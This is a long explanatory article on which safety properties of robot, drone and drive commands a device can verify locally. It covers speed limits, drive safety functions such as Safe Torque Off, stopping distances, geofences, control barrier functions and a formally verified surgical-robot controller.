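# Which safety properties of physical commands can be checked locally

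## What does it mean to check a physical command locally?

Robot arms, drones and infusion pumps turn commands from a computer into movement, force or flow. A command might set a target speed, position, torque or dose. A program inside the device can test a command before the motors act on it, and refuse it if it fails. Some tests need only the command and facts about the device. Others need facts about the room, the patient or the person who gave the order, which the device may have no way to get. The protection a device can give on its own, whoever or whatever sends the commands, depends on which tests it has enough information to run.

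The example here is an industrial robot arm on a fixed base, with a tool at its end. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes its parts. The manipulator is the arm itself, made up of the frame, the joints, and the actuators (motors or other drives) that move the joints. The controller is the computer that reads the sensors and sends command signals to the arm and the tool. The tool can be a gripper, a welding torch, a drill or a blade, and can be swapped for another on the same arm. Engineers track the tool's motion through one reference point, the tool centre point, which on a knife would normally be at the tip.

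A device model is a mathematical description of this machine: its geometry, masses, motor limits, delays and braking ability. A specification is a formal statement of what the device must or must not do, for instance that the tool centre point stays below 250 mm/s. A proof certificate is a proof that a command or a program meets its specification, written out so that a simple program can verify it line by line. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s: software that travels with a formal proof of its own compliance. It works because proofs are hard to find and easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a verifier for the Metamath proof language that takes only 300 lines of Python. (For a plain speed limit the device can skip the certificate and do the arithmetic itself. Certificates become worthwhile when the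 derivation is long, as for a whole path that ends in a stop.)

Local checks matter for AI because AI systems now write the programs that issue physical commands. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey coding agents that write and repair programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, where the code has no ready-made test suite and every physical trial takes time or money. One proposed answer is guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, defines it by three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a quantitative guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative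 to the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to hardware through what they call provable contracts (an idea still in dispute), so that drones, robots and DNA synthesisers act only on proof. According to the position paper, a verifier without a world model can handle only specifications about a system's inputs and outputs, not about outcomes. In a local check, the world model covers only the device, so it matters which specifications can still be verified.

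### The inputs and the definition

A check on the arm could draw on six kinds of information:

- the command, such as "turn the base joint at 0.3 radians per second";
- the device model, including the shape and length of the tool;
- the device's measured state: joint angles, joint speeds, motor currents;
- its history: what it has done and measured so far (for an infusion pump, the amount of drug delivered in the past hour);
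- the surroundings: people, objects, tissue, terrain, other machines;
- the purpose: what the person or system that issues the command means to bring about by it.

A local check uses the command, the device model, the measured state and the history, and nothing else. A property is local if its verdict is the same in all surroundings that agree on those four inputs. In symbols, let $P(c,m,s,h,e)$ be true when command $c$ is acceptable for a device with model $m$, measured state $s$ and history $h$ in surroundings $e$. Then $P$ is local when

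$$P(c,m,s,h,e_1)=P(c,m,s,h,e_2)$$

for every choice of $c$, $m$, $s$ and $h$ and every pair of surroundings $e_1$ and $e_2$ compatible with them. Purpose gets the same treatment: if the verdict changes with the intention behind an otherwise identical command, the property is not local either.

A test follows directly. Suppose someone finds two surroundings in which the same command, on the same device with the same state and history, deserves different verdicts. A local check receives identical inputs in both cases, so it returns the same answer in both, and in one of them that answer is wrong. More computing power does not help, and neither does a cleverer algorithm, because nothing in the inputs tells the two cases apart. One such pair settles the matter against locality. To establish locality takes more work: someone has to derive the verdict from the four inputs alone. (Some properties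 raise a separate difficulty. No finite history can refute "the brake is eventually applied", whatever the surroundings.)

The two cases being compared must produce the same measured state. If a hand already presses against the arm, the motor currents differ from those of an arm that moves freely, so the comparison proves nothing. A hand ten centimetres ahead of the tool doesn't affect the arm's own readings, so that case can be fairly compared with an empty room.

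### Speed passes the test and injury fails it

The 250 mm/s (10 inches per second) limit comes from the practice of programming a robot while standing next to it. OSHA (1987) cited it as the maximum speed recommended for such sessions in the American robot standard of the time. The 2025 edition now requires a reduced-speed function with a limit no greater than 250 mm/s, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the international committee on robot standards.

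A check that the tool moves slower than 250 mm/s calculates the tool's speed from the joint speeds. For an arm with one joint and a tool centre point 0.8 m from the joint's axis, a joint speed of 0.3 radians per second moves the tool at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 m/s, or 240 mm/s, so the check permits the command. At 0.35 radians per second, the tool would move at 280 mm/s, so the check refuses the command. With several joints, the formula becomes $v = J(q)\,\dot q$, where $q$ lists the joint angles, $\dot q$ lists the joint speeds, and $J$ is a matrix that follows from the arm's geometry. A careful check adds a margin for overshoot, which also comes from the device model. The property is local because the result is the same whether or not people are in the room.

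Strictly, the local property is that the motors drive the tool at less than 250 mm/s relative to the arm's base. A forklift that rams the arm can move the tool faster than any command would, and on a mobile platform the tool's speed over the floor also depends on the platform's motion. This correction is small, but it shows that the exact wording of a property can decide whether a local check exists for it.

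By this test, "the tool injures nobody" is not a local property. Suppose the arm sweeps a knife across a table at 240 mm/s. In one room the table is empty, and in another a technician's hand lies in the knife's path, not yet touched. The command, device model, measured state and history are the same in both rooms, but the knife cuts someone only in the second.

Measurements with blades suggest that a stricter speed limit could not stand in for it. In *A combined experimental and numerical study of stab-penetration forces*, Ní Annaidh, Cassidy and colleagues (2020) used a testing machine to drive kitchen knives into pig skin, a synthetic substitute and a few samples of human skin. A carving knife went through human skin at 100 mm per minute, about 1.7 mm/s or one 150th of the robot limit. At such speeds the blades needed a force of only 15 to 17 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre and a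 half of water. Closed scissors and screwdrivers bounced off at 1 m/s, four times the limit, without visible damage to the target.

*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It reports drop tests on surrogates for the human hand, and concludes that contact below 0.5 m/s can avoid open skin, muscle and bone injuries even with edged or pointed objects, and up to 1 m/s for some combinations of robot and payload mass. The two results are compatible because a dropped weight gives up its energy and stops, whereas a testing machine keeps pushing until the blade is through. A robot arm may do either. So a speed limit can protect a hand, given premises about the tool, the effective mass and what happens after first contact. The device model can include the tool and the masses, but whether the tool hits a hand rather than an eye or a throat depends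 on the surroundings.

Robot standards make much the same distinction. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery" and leaves the finished installation to a second part, because the hazards depend on how the robot is used. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified as collaborative. OSHA notes that even a harmless-looking robot that lifts 3 kg can be used in a very dangerous application.

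### The worst-case check

There is a way to get a local check for a property that is not local, at a price. A worst-case check permits a command only if it is acceptable in every surrounding considered possible. If $E$ is the set of those surroundings, the check computes

$$W(c,m,s,h) = \text{true exactly when } P(c,m,s,h,e) \text{ holds for all } e \in E.$$

The actual surroundings are no longer an input, so $W$ is local, provided that $E$ is fixed in advance or depends only on the device's own data. If $W$ permits a command and the actual surroundings lie in $E$, the command is acceptable. But $W$ is stricter than $P$, because it also rejects commands that would do no harm in the actual surroundings. In the knife example, it rejects the sweep across the empty table because the table might not have been empty. If the property was already local, $W$ and $P$ coincide, so $W$ rejects no additional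 commands.

This construction fits within guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of building a world model by the safety each would give. The top level uses no world model and requires specifications to hold in every possible world. According to the paper, this level may be attainable for a system's sensors but not for social phenomena. For human beings, whose behaviour nobody can model both accurately and legibly, the paper suggests using a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to establish the specification for each one.

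How much a worst-case check forbids depends on the tool and on $E$. The check may allow plenty of useful movements for a soft, light gripper with a force cap, but perhaps none for a scalpel. For any command that moves the blade, the possible surroundings include one in which somebody's wrist lies just ahead of the edge, so the check must reject the command. Moving more slowly doesn't help, because a knife can pierce skin at under 2 mm/s. A force cap doesn't help either, because the patient's skin and the nurse's skin can be cut with about the same force, so a cap low enough to protect the nurse would also prevent the surgeon from making the incision. The only remaining option is to hold the blade still, and even then somebody can walk into it.

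The obvious remedy is to shrink $E$. ISO does this by limiting its robot standard to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (the scope published in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes medical robots). A fence around the arm shrinks $E$ further. If no person can be within reach, the check can permit almost any command. But "no person is within reach" is then a premise, which the proof assumes rather than establishes. This premise failed in one accident in OSHA's manual, when a worker entered the restricted space of a robot in automatic operation and the arm pinned the worker against what the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA lists inadequate perimeter guarding among the possible causes.

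### What a local proof takes for granted

Local proofs depend on premises too, even for a simple property like speed. The calculation above uses joint angles and speeds that the arm's own sensors measure, and numbers from the device model. If any of these is wrong, the tool can still move too fast even though the proof is valid.

*Safe Working Procedures*, a chapter of a robot manual, warns users not to change the transmission gear ratio or other kinematic parameters, because this affects the 250 mm/s safety function. Suppose the arm measures speed at the motor and divides it by a recorded gear ratio of 100, but the true ratio is 80. The joint then turns 25% faster than the controller calculates, so a tool with a computed speed of 240 mm/s moves at 300 mm/s. OSHA notes that a component malfunction can also change a robot's velocity despite the functions that monitor it.

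More elaborate proofs need more premises. *Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies finite motion programs for robots, but its guarantee holds on the real machine only if the geometric bounds in the proof are valid, the motion makes progress, and the controller implements the contract described in the proof. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), AI agents submit proofs before their requested operations run, and the assumptions cover every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside.

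Engineers can test some of these premises. For instance, a second sensor on the far side of the gearbox would expose the wrong gear ratio, because the two measured speeds would no longer differ by a factor of 100. The check would then rest on the premise that the two sensors do not fail together.

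## Which limits can a motor drive enforce by itself?

A motor drive sits between the controller and the motor. It receives a command, such as a target speed, and turns mains electricity into the current that makes the motor follow it. Because the drive can measure the motor's motion, it can check that motion against a limit without information from outside the machine. Makers of industrial drives already build in duplicate measurements and circuits that cut the motor's power when the readings indicate a problem.

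The international standard for the safety functions of motor drives is IEC 61800-5-2, *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines seventeen functions, which it calls safety sub-functions because a drive usually supplies only one part of a machine's protection. For example, if a worker opens a guard door, a switch on the door detects it, a safety controller orders a stop, and the drive carries out the stop. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) explain how the functions work inside real drives in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, written for IFA, the German institute for occupational safety, which tests and certifies such products.

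A check that calculates the tool's speed from a command can refuse the command before anything moves. Most of a drive's safety functions instead measure the motion and react when it breaks a limit. The IEC standard does not cover whether commands are valid. A speed limit in the drive therefore works the same way whether a programming mistake, a broken controller or an AI system caused the excess speed, but the drive reacts only after the motor has exceeded the limit.

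### The stop functions

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and anything still moving coasts. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake under power, and the power goes off once they stand still. In a category 2 stop, they brake under power and keep it afterwards. The drive functions follow this scheme:

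- Safe Torque Off (STO) is a category 0 stop. The drive cuts off the power that could produce torque. It measures nothing and compares nothing.
- Safe Stop 1 (SS1) is a category 1 stop. The drive brakes the motor and then activates STO.
- Safe Stop 2 (SS2) is a category 2 stop. The drive brakes the motor and then holds it in place under power.
- Safe Operating Stop (SOS) is the state in which SS2 ends. The drive measures the motor's position and compares it with the position where the motor stopped. If the difference exceeds a set amount, the drive activates STO.

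SOS is for jobs in which a machine must stand still without losing its position. On a machine tool, for example, a worker may have to measure a half-finished part by hand. Cutting the power would let the axis shift slightly and spoil the part.

Versions of SS1 differ in what the drive monitors while it brakes. In one, the drive compares the motor's actual slowdown with a planned ramp and cuts the torque as soon as the motor departs from it. In another, the drive starts braking and activates STO after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing monitors the braking during this delay, so a faulty drive could let the motor run on or even accelerate it. They give the example of a sugar centrifuge with an unbalanced drum that weighs tons and could break loose, for which only the version with a monitored ramp is suitable.

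### How Safe Torque Off removes the torque

This type of electric motor turns because a magnetic field rotates inside it. To produce the field, the drive first converts alternating current from the mains to direct current. Six power transistors, three upper and three lower, then switch the direct current on and off in a rapid pattern that a microprocessor calculates. The pattern reaches the transistors through optocouplers, which transmit signals as light to keep the microprocessor's circuit electrically separate from the transistors' circuit.

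STO cuts the supply voltage to the optocouplers. The microprocessor may keep producing the switching pattern, but the pattern no longer reaches the transistors, so the field and the torque disappear. In one common design, the upper three transistors and the lower three have separate shut-off circuits. Current can flow through the motor only if an upper and a lower transistor are on together, so either circuit can remove the torque even if the other has failed.

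If a transistor fails as a short circuit, it blows a fuse or destroys its neighbours and the machine stops working, while an open circuit reduces the torque. Werner and colleagues rule out that interference or a broken component in the power stage could produce by chance the complicated switching pattern needed to keep the motor turning. The motor can still jerk if two particular faults occur together, and one with a single pair of magnetic poles can then turn by up to half a revolution. That could injure someone who is clamping a milling tool by hand, so such a machine may also need a mechanical brake.

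One of the two shut-off circuits can also fail without anyone noticing, because the other still shuts off the motor. The drive or the machine's controller therefore has to test each circuit separately. If a test would interrupt the machine's work and no better solution exists, IEC accepts test intervals between one day and one year, depending on how reliable the function has to be. If a test is missed, the machine must automatically block operation.

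### Limits on motion

Five functions limit how a motor moves. They all work by comparing a measurement with a stored number:

| Function | What the drive measures | What it compares this with | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely Limited Speed (SLS) | motor speed | a maximum speed | the drive stops the motor |
| Safely Limited Acceleration (SLA) | rate of change of speed | a maximum acceleration or deceleration | the drive stops the motor |
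| Safe Direction (SDI) | movement in the wrong direction | a small permitted distance | the drive stops the motor |
| Safely Limited Increment (SLI) | distance since the start command | a maximum step | the drive stops the motor, then STO or SOS |
| Safely Limited Position (SLP) | absolute position | one or more fixed end points | STO or SOS |

SLA can keep a grinding wheel from bursting or an open vessel from spilling. SDI can keep a machine part from moving towards the operator, and SLI lets an operator move a printing press forward in short steps. SLP can restrict the working range of a robot arm, though the end point must allow for the arm's stopping distance. The standard also includes limits for torque and motor temperature.

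Some functions only produce a signal. Safe Speed Monitor, for instance, signals that the motor is below a certain speed so that a guard door can unlock. Unlike the other functions, Safe Brake Control (SBC) acts on a part outside the drive, by sending a signal to a mechanical brake. Manufacturers also sell versions of the motion limits that only report a violation. A higher-level controller can then brake all the axes of a machine together, according to Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment.

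To set up SLS for the arm with one joint, an engineer converts the tool's speed limit into a motor speed. The tool is 0.8 m from the joint's axis, so a limit of 250 mm/s corresponds to a joint speed of 0.3125 radians per second. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor turns at 31.25 radians per second, or about 298 revolutions per minute, and the engineer stores this number in the drive. Two encoders (sensors that measure the angle of a shaft) send their readings to two separate processors. Each processor calculates the speed and compares it with the stored number. The processors also compare their data with each other and test their own inputs and outputs. If either finds an excessive speed or a fault, it can stop the motor through its own shut-off circuit.

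The encoders need checks too. A common type produces two signals, the sine and the cosine of the shaft angle $\varphi$, which must always satisfy

$$\sin^2\varphi+\cos^2\varphi=1.$$

At 30 degrees, the encoder's sine and cosine signals are 0.5 and 0.866, and their squares add up to 1. If a broken wire sets the sine signal to zero, the sum drops to 0.75 and the drive detects the fault. But this test cannot detect an encoder that has come loose from the motor, because the encoder's disc then stands still and its signals stay at 0.5 and 0.866. The drive calculates a speed of zero while the motor turns.

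IFA's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013) describes two remedies. Engineers can use two encoders mounted so that no single fault can disable both, or one encoder with a coupling so strong that they may leave its breakage out of the analysis. Specialists call the second remedy a fault exclusion, and a proof would include it as a premise. Neither remedy reveals a wrong gear ratio if all the encoders are on the motor's side of the gearbox.

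SLS also applies to one motor at a time. Suppose two joints of an arm can each move the tool at 200 mm/s in the same direction. If both move at once, the tool moves at 400 mm/s even though each drive stays within its limit. To limit the tool's speed, either a safety controller has to combine the readings from all the joints, or each joint needs a limit low enough for the worst combination.

The drive cannot derive the right limit either. Werner and colleagues state that no rotational speed is generally considered safe for operators, and that the accepted values vary by machine. A machine usually activates SLS only in certain modes, such as when a worker sets it up with the guards open. A fault in the mode switch could leave the limit inactive, so Werner and colleagues treat mode selection as a safety function itself.

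### How often the protection may fail

Engineers grade these functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. IEC uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. Robots and machine tools often need PL d. According to IFA, PL d means at least $10^{-7}$ and less than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. SIL 3, the highest level that IEC 61800-5-2 covers, requires a failure rate ten times lower.

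The IEC defines a dangerous failure as one that puts the machine into a hazardous or potentially hazardous state, or that makes the safety function less likely to work. With SLS, such a failure leads to an accident only if the motor goes too fast while the monitor is out of order and somebody is in the way.

Automatic tests lower the rate of undetected dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage is the standard's term for the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. If a circuit fails dangerously $10^{-5}$ times per hour and the tests detect 99% of these failures, $10^{-7}$ per hour remain undetected. IFA credits the sine and cosine test with a coverage of at least 99%, provided that the coupling holds.

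These rates are low for one machine but add up across many. A thousand drives running continuously accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year. That means between 1 and 9 dangerous failures a year at PL d, or one every 1 to 11 years at SIL 3.

Failure rates also add up within a machine. The rate for a complete speed limit is the sum of the rates for the encoder and the drive. Werner and colleagues mention machines on which up to 20 hazardous movements could injure a person at the same spot. If each had a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, the total would be $2\times10^{-6}$, too high for PL d. The third revision of ISO 13849-1 deals with this by letting engineers assess the hazards separately instead of adding their rates, with no change to the hardware.

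A proof that the tool stays below 250 mm/s holds only if the sensors, processors and shut-off circuits work. An integrity level sets a numerical limit on how often they may fail, so it is a different kind of guarantee from a theorem.

The number covers only random hardware failures. Component wear can't be used to estimate how often design and software errors will occur, so for these the standard sets requirements on how the manufacturer develops and tests the drive. The standard excludes security. If an intruder or an AI system with access to the settings raises the speed limit from 250 to 2,500 mm/s, the drive will enforce the new limit at the same integrity level as the old one.

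### How fast the motor gets before the drive reacts

IEC defines SLS as a function that "prevents the motor from exceeding the specified speed limit". In practice, as Werner and colleagues explain, nearly all the functions except STO are monitors. An ordinary controller without any redundancy runs the motor, and the monitor intervenes when something has already gone wrong. Meanwhile the motor can continue to accelerate. If $v_L$ is the limit, $a$ the greatest acceleration and $t_r$ the time from the violation until the drive responds, the highest speed before the response is

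$$v_{\max}=v_L+a\,t_r.$$

With a limit of 250 mm/s, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 20 ms, the axis can speed up by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 m/s and reach 350 mm/s. That is 40% above the limit, even though the drive's safety function has worked as designed. The axis also travels 6 mm in those 20 ms, before braking begins.

An engineer who needs the axis to stay below 250 mm/s therefore has to set the drive's limit at 150 mm/s. The machine must then also work below 150 mm/s, or the monitor will keep stopping it. A monitor that reacts faster can be set closer to 250 mm/s. With a separate monitoring device that needs 100 ms, the same axis could reach 750 mm/s, and no limit above zero would keep it below 250 mm/s. Werner and colleagues therefore prefer monitors inside the drive, at least for motors with very high accelerations.

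The acceleration in this formula is calculated from the motor's maximum torque and the mass it moves, both taken from the device model. If the arm swaps a heavy tool for a light one, the acceleration rises and the old setting may be too high. The formula covers only the time before the drive responds. The drive can then brake the motor as fast as possible if its control still works, but if a control fault caused the overspeed, it may have to cut the torque and let the motor coast.

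### Loads that fall when the torque disappears

All of these responses end, if necessary, in STO. That makes sense for a saw or a conveyor belt, which is harmless once it has no power and has come to rest. Werner and colleagues note that engineers normally assume the same of all machines. The assumption fails when something other than the motor can move the load. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a drive manual, describes STO as a way to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor, and warns that external forces may require additional brakes.

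Gravity is the most common of these forces. If a motor holds up a vertical axis and the drive cuts its torque, the axis can drop. A load in free fall passes 250 mm/s after about 25 ms, so on a vertical axis without a brake, cutting torque in response to a speed violation can cause a worse one. With a brake that takes 100 ms to engage, a freely falling load drops about 5 cm and reaches almost 1 m/s before the brake grips. Friction in the gearbox slows the fall, and some gearboxes prevent it.

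SOS can hold the load only while the drive has power and works. After a power cut, some drives can use the energy stored in their direct-current circuit to run their electronics and bring an axis to a controlled stop. Others lose torque as soon as the mains supply fails. A vertical axis therefore needs a mechanical brake if people can reach under it. The usual type closes by spring force and needs power to stay open, so it grips when the power fails. The drive operates it through SBC.

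A local guarantee for the vertical axis also depends on the brake. ISO 13849-1 normally covers a safety function from the sensor to the element that switches the power, but not the motor. For vertical axes, Werner and colleagues extend the analysis to the motor and the brake, because the load could fall if either failed. They recommend that the machine regularly test the brake by pushing against it with 1.3 times the greatest load torque, and measure the stopping distance at least once a year. A brake can pass the torque test and still take longer to stop a moving load, for example because its linings have hardened.

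A robot that balances on legs or wheels falls over when its motors lose torque, and clamping every joint may not keep it upright. It could lower itself to the ground before cutting the torque, much as in SS1, but then the motors and controller must still work when something else has failed. As of 2019, Werner and colleagues knew of no drive with built-in safety functions whose control and power stages had enough redundancy to guarantee this. Whether the fall does harm depends on who or what is next to the robot.

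ISO is preparing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. When work on it began, no published ISO safety standard covered such robots in industry. The proposal, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps: the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots leaves out industrial workplaces. In June 2026 the text was still a committee draft, open for consultation among experts. A project to adopt it as a European standard had begun that March.

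*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), an article by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, describes loss of stability as the particular challenge. Novanta says the work began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, so the standard would be finished around mid-2028. The first part deals with the robot alone, and ISO plans a second part on integrating it into a workplace. The draft covers legged and humanoid robots only where the public has no free access. It excludes robots in homes and hospitals and those controlled solely by a human operator.

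## How can a device prove that a movement stays within permitted space?

A drive's position limit restricts the range of one motor. To keep a whole arm away from a control cabinet or a wall, a program has to calculate the space the arm occupies from its shape and the positions of all its joints. A keep-out zone is a region that the device or its tool must not enter. A proof that the arm stays out of this zone has to cover the entire movement, including the distance the arm needs to stop.

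### From joint angles to the swept volume

Take an arm with two joints that moves in a horizontal plane. The upper arm is 0.5 m long, and the forearm and tool together measure 0.3 m. If the upper arm points in direction $q_1$ and the elbow adds a bend of $q_2$, the tool centre point is at

$$x=0.5\cos q_1+0.3\cos(q_1+q_2),\qquad y=0.5\sin q_1+0.3\sin(q_1+q_2).$$

With $q_1$ = 30° and $q_2$ = 60°, this gives x = 0.43 m and y = 0.55 m. The same trigonometry gives the position of every other point on the arm, so the program can calculate the region $B(q)$ that the arm fills when its joint angles are $q$. The swept volume of a movement is the union of these regions over its whole duration $T$:

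$$V=\bigcup_{0\le t\le T}B(q(t)).$$

If $V$ does not overlap the keep-out zone, the arm never enters it.

Checking only the start and target positions would miss collisions in between. Suppose the arm swings from 0° to 90° at the base with its elbow straight. A post 0.6 m from the base in the 45° direction is clear of both end positions, but the arm hits it halfway.

A program can't calculate infinitely many positions, so it checks a finite number and adds a margin. If it checks the swing in steps of 0.01 radians, no point on the 0.8 m arm moves more than 8 mm between two checked positions, so every point is always within 4 mm of a place the program has checked. The program therefore enlarges the arm's outline by 4 mm. If none of the enlarged outlines touches the zone, the real arm stays clear throughout the swing. The check also rejects some movements that would have missed the zone by a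 few millimetres.

This check is local if the zone is defined relative to the arm's base, because it then uses only the command, the device model and the measured joint angles. The device model must also include whatever the gripper holds. If it omits a 30 cm rod that the arm has picked up, the arm sweeps more space than the program calculates, and the program can't work out the rod's length from the joint angles.

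### Whether a point lies inside a zone

Rounding errors can make a computer wrong about something as basic as whether a point lies inside a region. NASA's software library PolyCARP checks this for drones, using zones that are polygons with a minimum and a maximum altitude. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues) describes one of its methods. The program shifts the coordinates so that the drone is at the origin. It then goes around the polygon and counts how often the edges cross the coordinate axes, adding counterclockwise crossings and subtracting clockwise ones. For a square with the drone in the middle, each of the four edges crosses one axis, so the total is 4. A total of 0 means the drone is outside.

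In one of their examples, a point lies outside the polygon, about $2\times10^{-16}$ from an edge, but the computer's rounded arithmetic puts it inside. Drones don't need such precision, but rounding can also produce a wrong count for a distant edge. The team reports a conjecture that these errors cancel out over the whole polygon, but knows of no proof.

Moscato and colleagues handle rounding errors with a modified program that returns a warning when these errors might affect the result. Where the original program tests whether a number is at least 0, the new one tests whether it is at least $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the rounding error. Anything in between triggers the warning, which a drone can treat as a violation to err on the safe side. The researchers proved with PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that every answer other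 than a warning agrees with exact arithmetic. They assume that the exact method itself correctly identifies the inside of a polygon. An earlier proof shows that the method agrees with a different algorithm, but does not show that it matches a definition of "inside" that is independent of any algorithm.

### The distance needed to stop

A position outside the zone may still be unsafe if the device arrives there too fast. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ before braking begins and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

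$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the tool covers 5 cm before it starts to brake and 6.25 cm while braking, about 11 cm in total. A command that brings the tool within 5 cm of the boundary at this speed must therefore fail the check, even though the target position is permitted. At 1 m/s the stopping distance is 35 cm, more than three times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

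For an arm, the program has to add the stopping path to the swept volume. If one joint stops sooner than another, the tool leaves its planned path, so the device must either slow all the joints in step or check every position that uneven braking could produce.

A drone has the further problem that it learns its position only at intervals and with some error. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues (2018), in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, calculate how far from a boundary a drone must receive a warning:

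$$d^*=c\,\Delta p+2\sigma+\frac{c^2}{2a}.$$

Here $c$ is the speed towards the boundary, $\Delta p$ the time between position readings and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the position error. For example, a drone approaching at 5 m/s, with a reading every 0.2 s, a standard deviation of 1 m and a deceleration of 2 m/s², needs 1 + 2 + 6.25 = 9.25 m. Solving the equation for $c$ gives the highest permitted speed at each distance, which for this drone is 3.1 m/s at 5 m from the boundary.

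The team built a filter that passes on the pilot's command if the predicted flight respects this speed limit. Otherwise, it multiplies the command by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies the limit. They tested it in a simulated inspection flight around a building, adding noise to the commands to imitate a human pilot. The drone entered the keep-out zone at several places without the filter but stayed out with it.

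The proof by Balachandran and colleagues covers only the braking term of the formula. It shows that the speed limit keeps the drone out when the time between readings and the position error are negligible. Position errors can also exceed the $2\sigma$ margin. If they follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 44 places the drone more than $2\sigma$ too far from the boundary. Balachandran and colleagues also note that the formula suits only aircraft that can stop in the air. A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn away, so its turn radius replaces the braking distance.

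### A safe continuation after every command

Every command must leave the device with a safe way to continue, whether by stopping or turning. Control engineers express this with an invariant set, which is a set of states, such as positions and speeds, from which the device can always choose a command that keeps it in the set. For an arm approaching a wall, the set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. The device rejects any command that would take the arm out of this set and brakes the arm instead.

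A control barrier function $h$ turns the set into a number that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. The device may carry out a command $u$ in state $x$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge not at all. If the inequality holds at every moment, $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

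Suppose a tool is at distance $d$ from a wall and the command sets its speed $u$ towards the wall. With $h=d$, the rate of change of $h$ is $-u$, so the rule becomes $u\le\alpha d$. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the tool may move at up to 1 m/s when it is half a metre away and up to 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. At the wall, it may only stay still or move away.

This version assumes the tool can change speed instantly. If it can brake no faster than a rate $a$, the engineer can use $h=d-v^2/(2a)$, the distance that would remain after full braking. Full braking keeps $h$ constant while the tool approaches, so a permitted command always exists.

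Real controllers also decide only at intervals. If the controller holds a speed for a time $\varepsilon$, the tool travels $u\varepsilon$ before the next decision, so $u$ must not exceed $d/\varepsilon$. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the same inequality for a water tank that must not overflow. With a water level $x$, a maximum $m$ and a controller that runs at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the net inflow $f$ must satisfy

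$$f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

If there is room for 5 more litres and the controller runs every 10 seconds, the tank can fill at no more than half a litre per second. A monitor that only checked whether the level exceeded the maximum would react after the tank had overflowed.

### A proof attempt that found a flaw

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applies such reasoning to a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. The robot senses the force of the surgeon's hand and moves the tool at a proportional speed. Before the operation, the surgeon defines the permitted space with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. Within a distance $D$ of a boundary, the robot reduces the tool's speed in proportion to the remaining distance, so that the tool stops at the boundary.

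An early version slowed all movement near a boundary, even movement away from it. A later version slowed only the part of the motion at right angles to the boundary. The team proved that this rule keeps the tool within the permitted space when there is one boundary and the controller reacts instantly. But the real controller can take up to 18.2 ms to react. If the width of the slow zone, $D$, were 2 mm, a tool moving faster than about 110 mm/s could cross the zone in that time. The team therefore redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path over the next interval and slow the tool in advance.

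Another problem arose where two boundary planes met at an acute angle, because the correction for one can push the tool through the other. For example, suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30°, with the tool deep in the corner. The surgeon pushes the tool downwards and further into the corner, at 10 mm/s in each direction. The robot removes the downward motion because of the floor. The remaining horizontal motion approaches the ceiling at 5 mm/s, so the robot cancels that approach with a correction at right angles to the ceiling. This correction gives the tool a downward speed of 4.3 mm/s and sends it through the floor. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but didn't know what effect it would have in practice.

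In the repaired design, the robot multiplies the whole velocity by a single factor between 0 and 1, the smallest that any boundary requires. This slows the tool without changing its direction, so the correction for one boundary cannot push it towards another. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the tool then stays within any number of flat boundaries at any angles in three dimensions. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

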